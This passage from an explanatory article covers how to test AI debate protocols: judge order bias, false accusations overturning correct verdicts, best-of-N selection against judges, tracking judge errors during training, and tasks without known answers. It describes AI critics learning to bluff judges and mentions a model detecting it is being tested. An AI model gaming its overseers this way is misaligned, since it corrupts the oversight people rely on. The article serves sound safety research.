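The developer also needs to run the identical debate twice, because some verdicts would change even then. Suttle and Lillis instead measured how consistently each judge ruled without arguments, and concluded that order nearly always had a substantially larger effect. That conclusion is doubtful for the most consistent judges. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual ruling 92% of the time without arguments, and reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts. Two runs of a judge that consistent could disagree up to 15% of the time by chance (2 × 0.92 × 0.08).

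Software can bias the results of a debate experiment. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes an experiment in which the program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. Some pairs of judges became about 30 points more accurate after debating, but the researchers had not saved the raw responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

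### Accusing correct answers

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides a good design for the third test. Its judges assessed work by AI agents and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed the same work three times without comment and three times with a note, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts. The note said that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, finding some requirements unmet when the judge had passed the work, or all of them met when the judge had failed it.

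The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the work anyway. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success, which is a problem for protocols that reward a critic for every rejection.

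Unlike a critic's speech, the note received no reply and seemed to come from a neutral expert. A debate judge may know that the critic wants to win. A developer should therefore put the accusation in the critic's turn and test it with and without a reply. The test could include one accusation for each pattern of decay: a charge of dishonesty, a demand for more proof, and a claim that the argument has an absurd consequence.

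The test also needs real objections to wrong answers, because a judge who ignored every critic would otherwise pass. If empty accusations work nearly as often as real objections, training gives debaters little incentive to make the real ones, which are harder to produce. Telling the judge to be careful probably won't be enough. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals that Brown and colleagues measured but didn't eliminate them, and they also prevented some helpful corrections.

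### Best-of-N sampling

Debaters in the first three tests have no chance to learn what wins. Best-of-N sampling imitates the effect of that learning without training the model. The model writes N versions of a statement, and the software keeps the one that does best with the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcadia Alignment used this method in its experiment on whether critics need training.

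Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question. Each solution had 50 critiques and each critique had 20 rebuttals, forming a tree of 50,000 complete debates per question. The judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The software then worked backwards from the end of each debate, choosing rebuttals that raised this probability, then critiques that lowered it, and finally the solution whose probability stayed highest.

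The strength of selection is adjustable. If the software draws n answers from a pool of N and keeps the best, the answer ranked r from the bottom has this chance of selection:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers can therefore vary the pressure on each side without generating anything new.

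Adding a critic reduced the harm from selecting only for the judge's approval, both on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it increased the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate on the proofs, but not on the programming problems or visual puzzles.

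An invented example with one right and one wrong solution suggests why choosing the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy. The numbers are the judge's probability that each solution is correct.

| | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right solution** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Wrong solution** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

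Without a critic, the software picks the wrong solution. It picks the right one whether it averages over the critiques or uses only the most damaging critique (0.60 against 0.20). A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post also found that averaging over many critiques helped a lot, but that selecting the harshest mostly did not.

The transcripts are worth checking by hand. One programming problem asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. For a walk starting in the middle of three points in a row, the proposer's formula gave 6. A critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, so the program and the critique were both wrong. The judge had rewarded a specific number without checking it, and a critic could use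 the same tactic against a correct program.

Arcadia Alignment puts the cost at about $500 a question for the debaters and $3 for the judge, or roughly $14,000 for 28 questions. Most of this pays for rebuttals. Without them, the tree needs 2,550 statements instead of more than 52,000.

Best-of-N can select only from what the model already writes. If a trick appears in one critique in 1,000, a set of 50 critiques has only about a 5% chance of including it, but training could make it common. Best-of-N also can't detect habits that build up from one question to the next. A protocol that fails this test is probably unsafe to train with, but one that passes still needs a trial run.

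### Watching the judge during training

The developer should pause the trial run at regular checkpoints and measure the judge's errors on fresh answers. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers at the start and 20% later. With 200 correct answers at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 0.035

The increase is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The table compares this with a sample of 50, using an alarm set at two standard errors.

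| Correct answers at each checkpoint | Size of the increase | Chance that the alarm goes off | Observed rate needed to trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 1.4 standard errors | 28% | 25% |
| **200** | 2.8 standard errors | 80% | 17% |

With 50 answers, the developer would probably miss a doubling of false rejections. Collecting 200 correct answers takes about 286 questions if the proposer gets 70% right. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Twenty independent checks would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one, so the developer should confirm an alarm on a new sample before acting on it.

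The judge may start rejecting more correct answers because the critic has learned to bluff, or because the proposer has improved and is solving harder problems, whose solutions are harder to follow. The developer can separate the two explanations by having each new version of the critic attack the same set of correct answers. If rejections rise on that set too, the critic is responsible.

A confirmed increase should end the project if people will rely on the verdicts. If the verdicts are only a reward, the developer can continue while answers improve, as they did in both 2026 training experiments, but should watch how fast the verdicts worsen. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the speed of this decline may matter more than how good the judge was at the start.

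### Questions nobody can mark

These tests rely on known answers, which the questions that most need debate don't have. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment to be systematically flawed on one fuzzy task, deciding what a safety experiment implies about a future model. A protocol could pass every test on mathematics and still fail on this task, because the judge cannot expose a bluff by working through a solution.

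The order test works even without known answers, and so does a test from Suttle and Lillis, who used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. They assigned four AI advocates to the two sides at random, so the merits of the cases should have cancelled out. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. A high win rate suggests that the advocates' skill is deciding cases, although a skilled advocate may also find better arguments. A low win rate isn't necessarily good either. One small model's verdicts seemed hard to change in these contests but changed easily when it was given only one side's arguments, which suggests that it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

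Forecasting questions eventually have known answers, so the developer can record the judge's probabilities before and after each debate and later check which were closer to what happened. The developer can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened but came after the models' training ended, provided the models can't look up the result. Unlike mathematics problems, forecasting questions also let debaters predict disasters. But a few dozen outcomes provide little evidence, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. No practical number of forecasts could test the claim that a road-safety plan adds a one in 800,000 chance of nuclear war.

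Expert panels are quicker. The experts should have far more time than the judge and reach their conclusions separately, before reading the debate, so that the debaters can't persuade them too. Disagreement among the experts limits how well the test can measure the judge's accuracy. If two experts agree on only 75% of research plans, at least one is wrong about each of the other 25%, so a judge who matches one expert 80% of the time may be no better than a judge who matches 70%. Experts can also share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible ether.

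A developer can also plant a flaw in a sound research plan and see whether the debate exposes it. Bowkis and colleagues mention a suitable mistake, in which an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. The developer should also run debates on the original plan to measure how often the critic persuades the judge to reject sound work. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and expect training on human approval to leave behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
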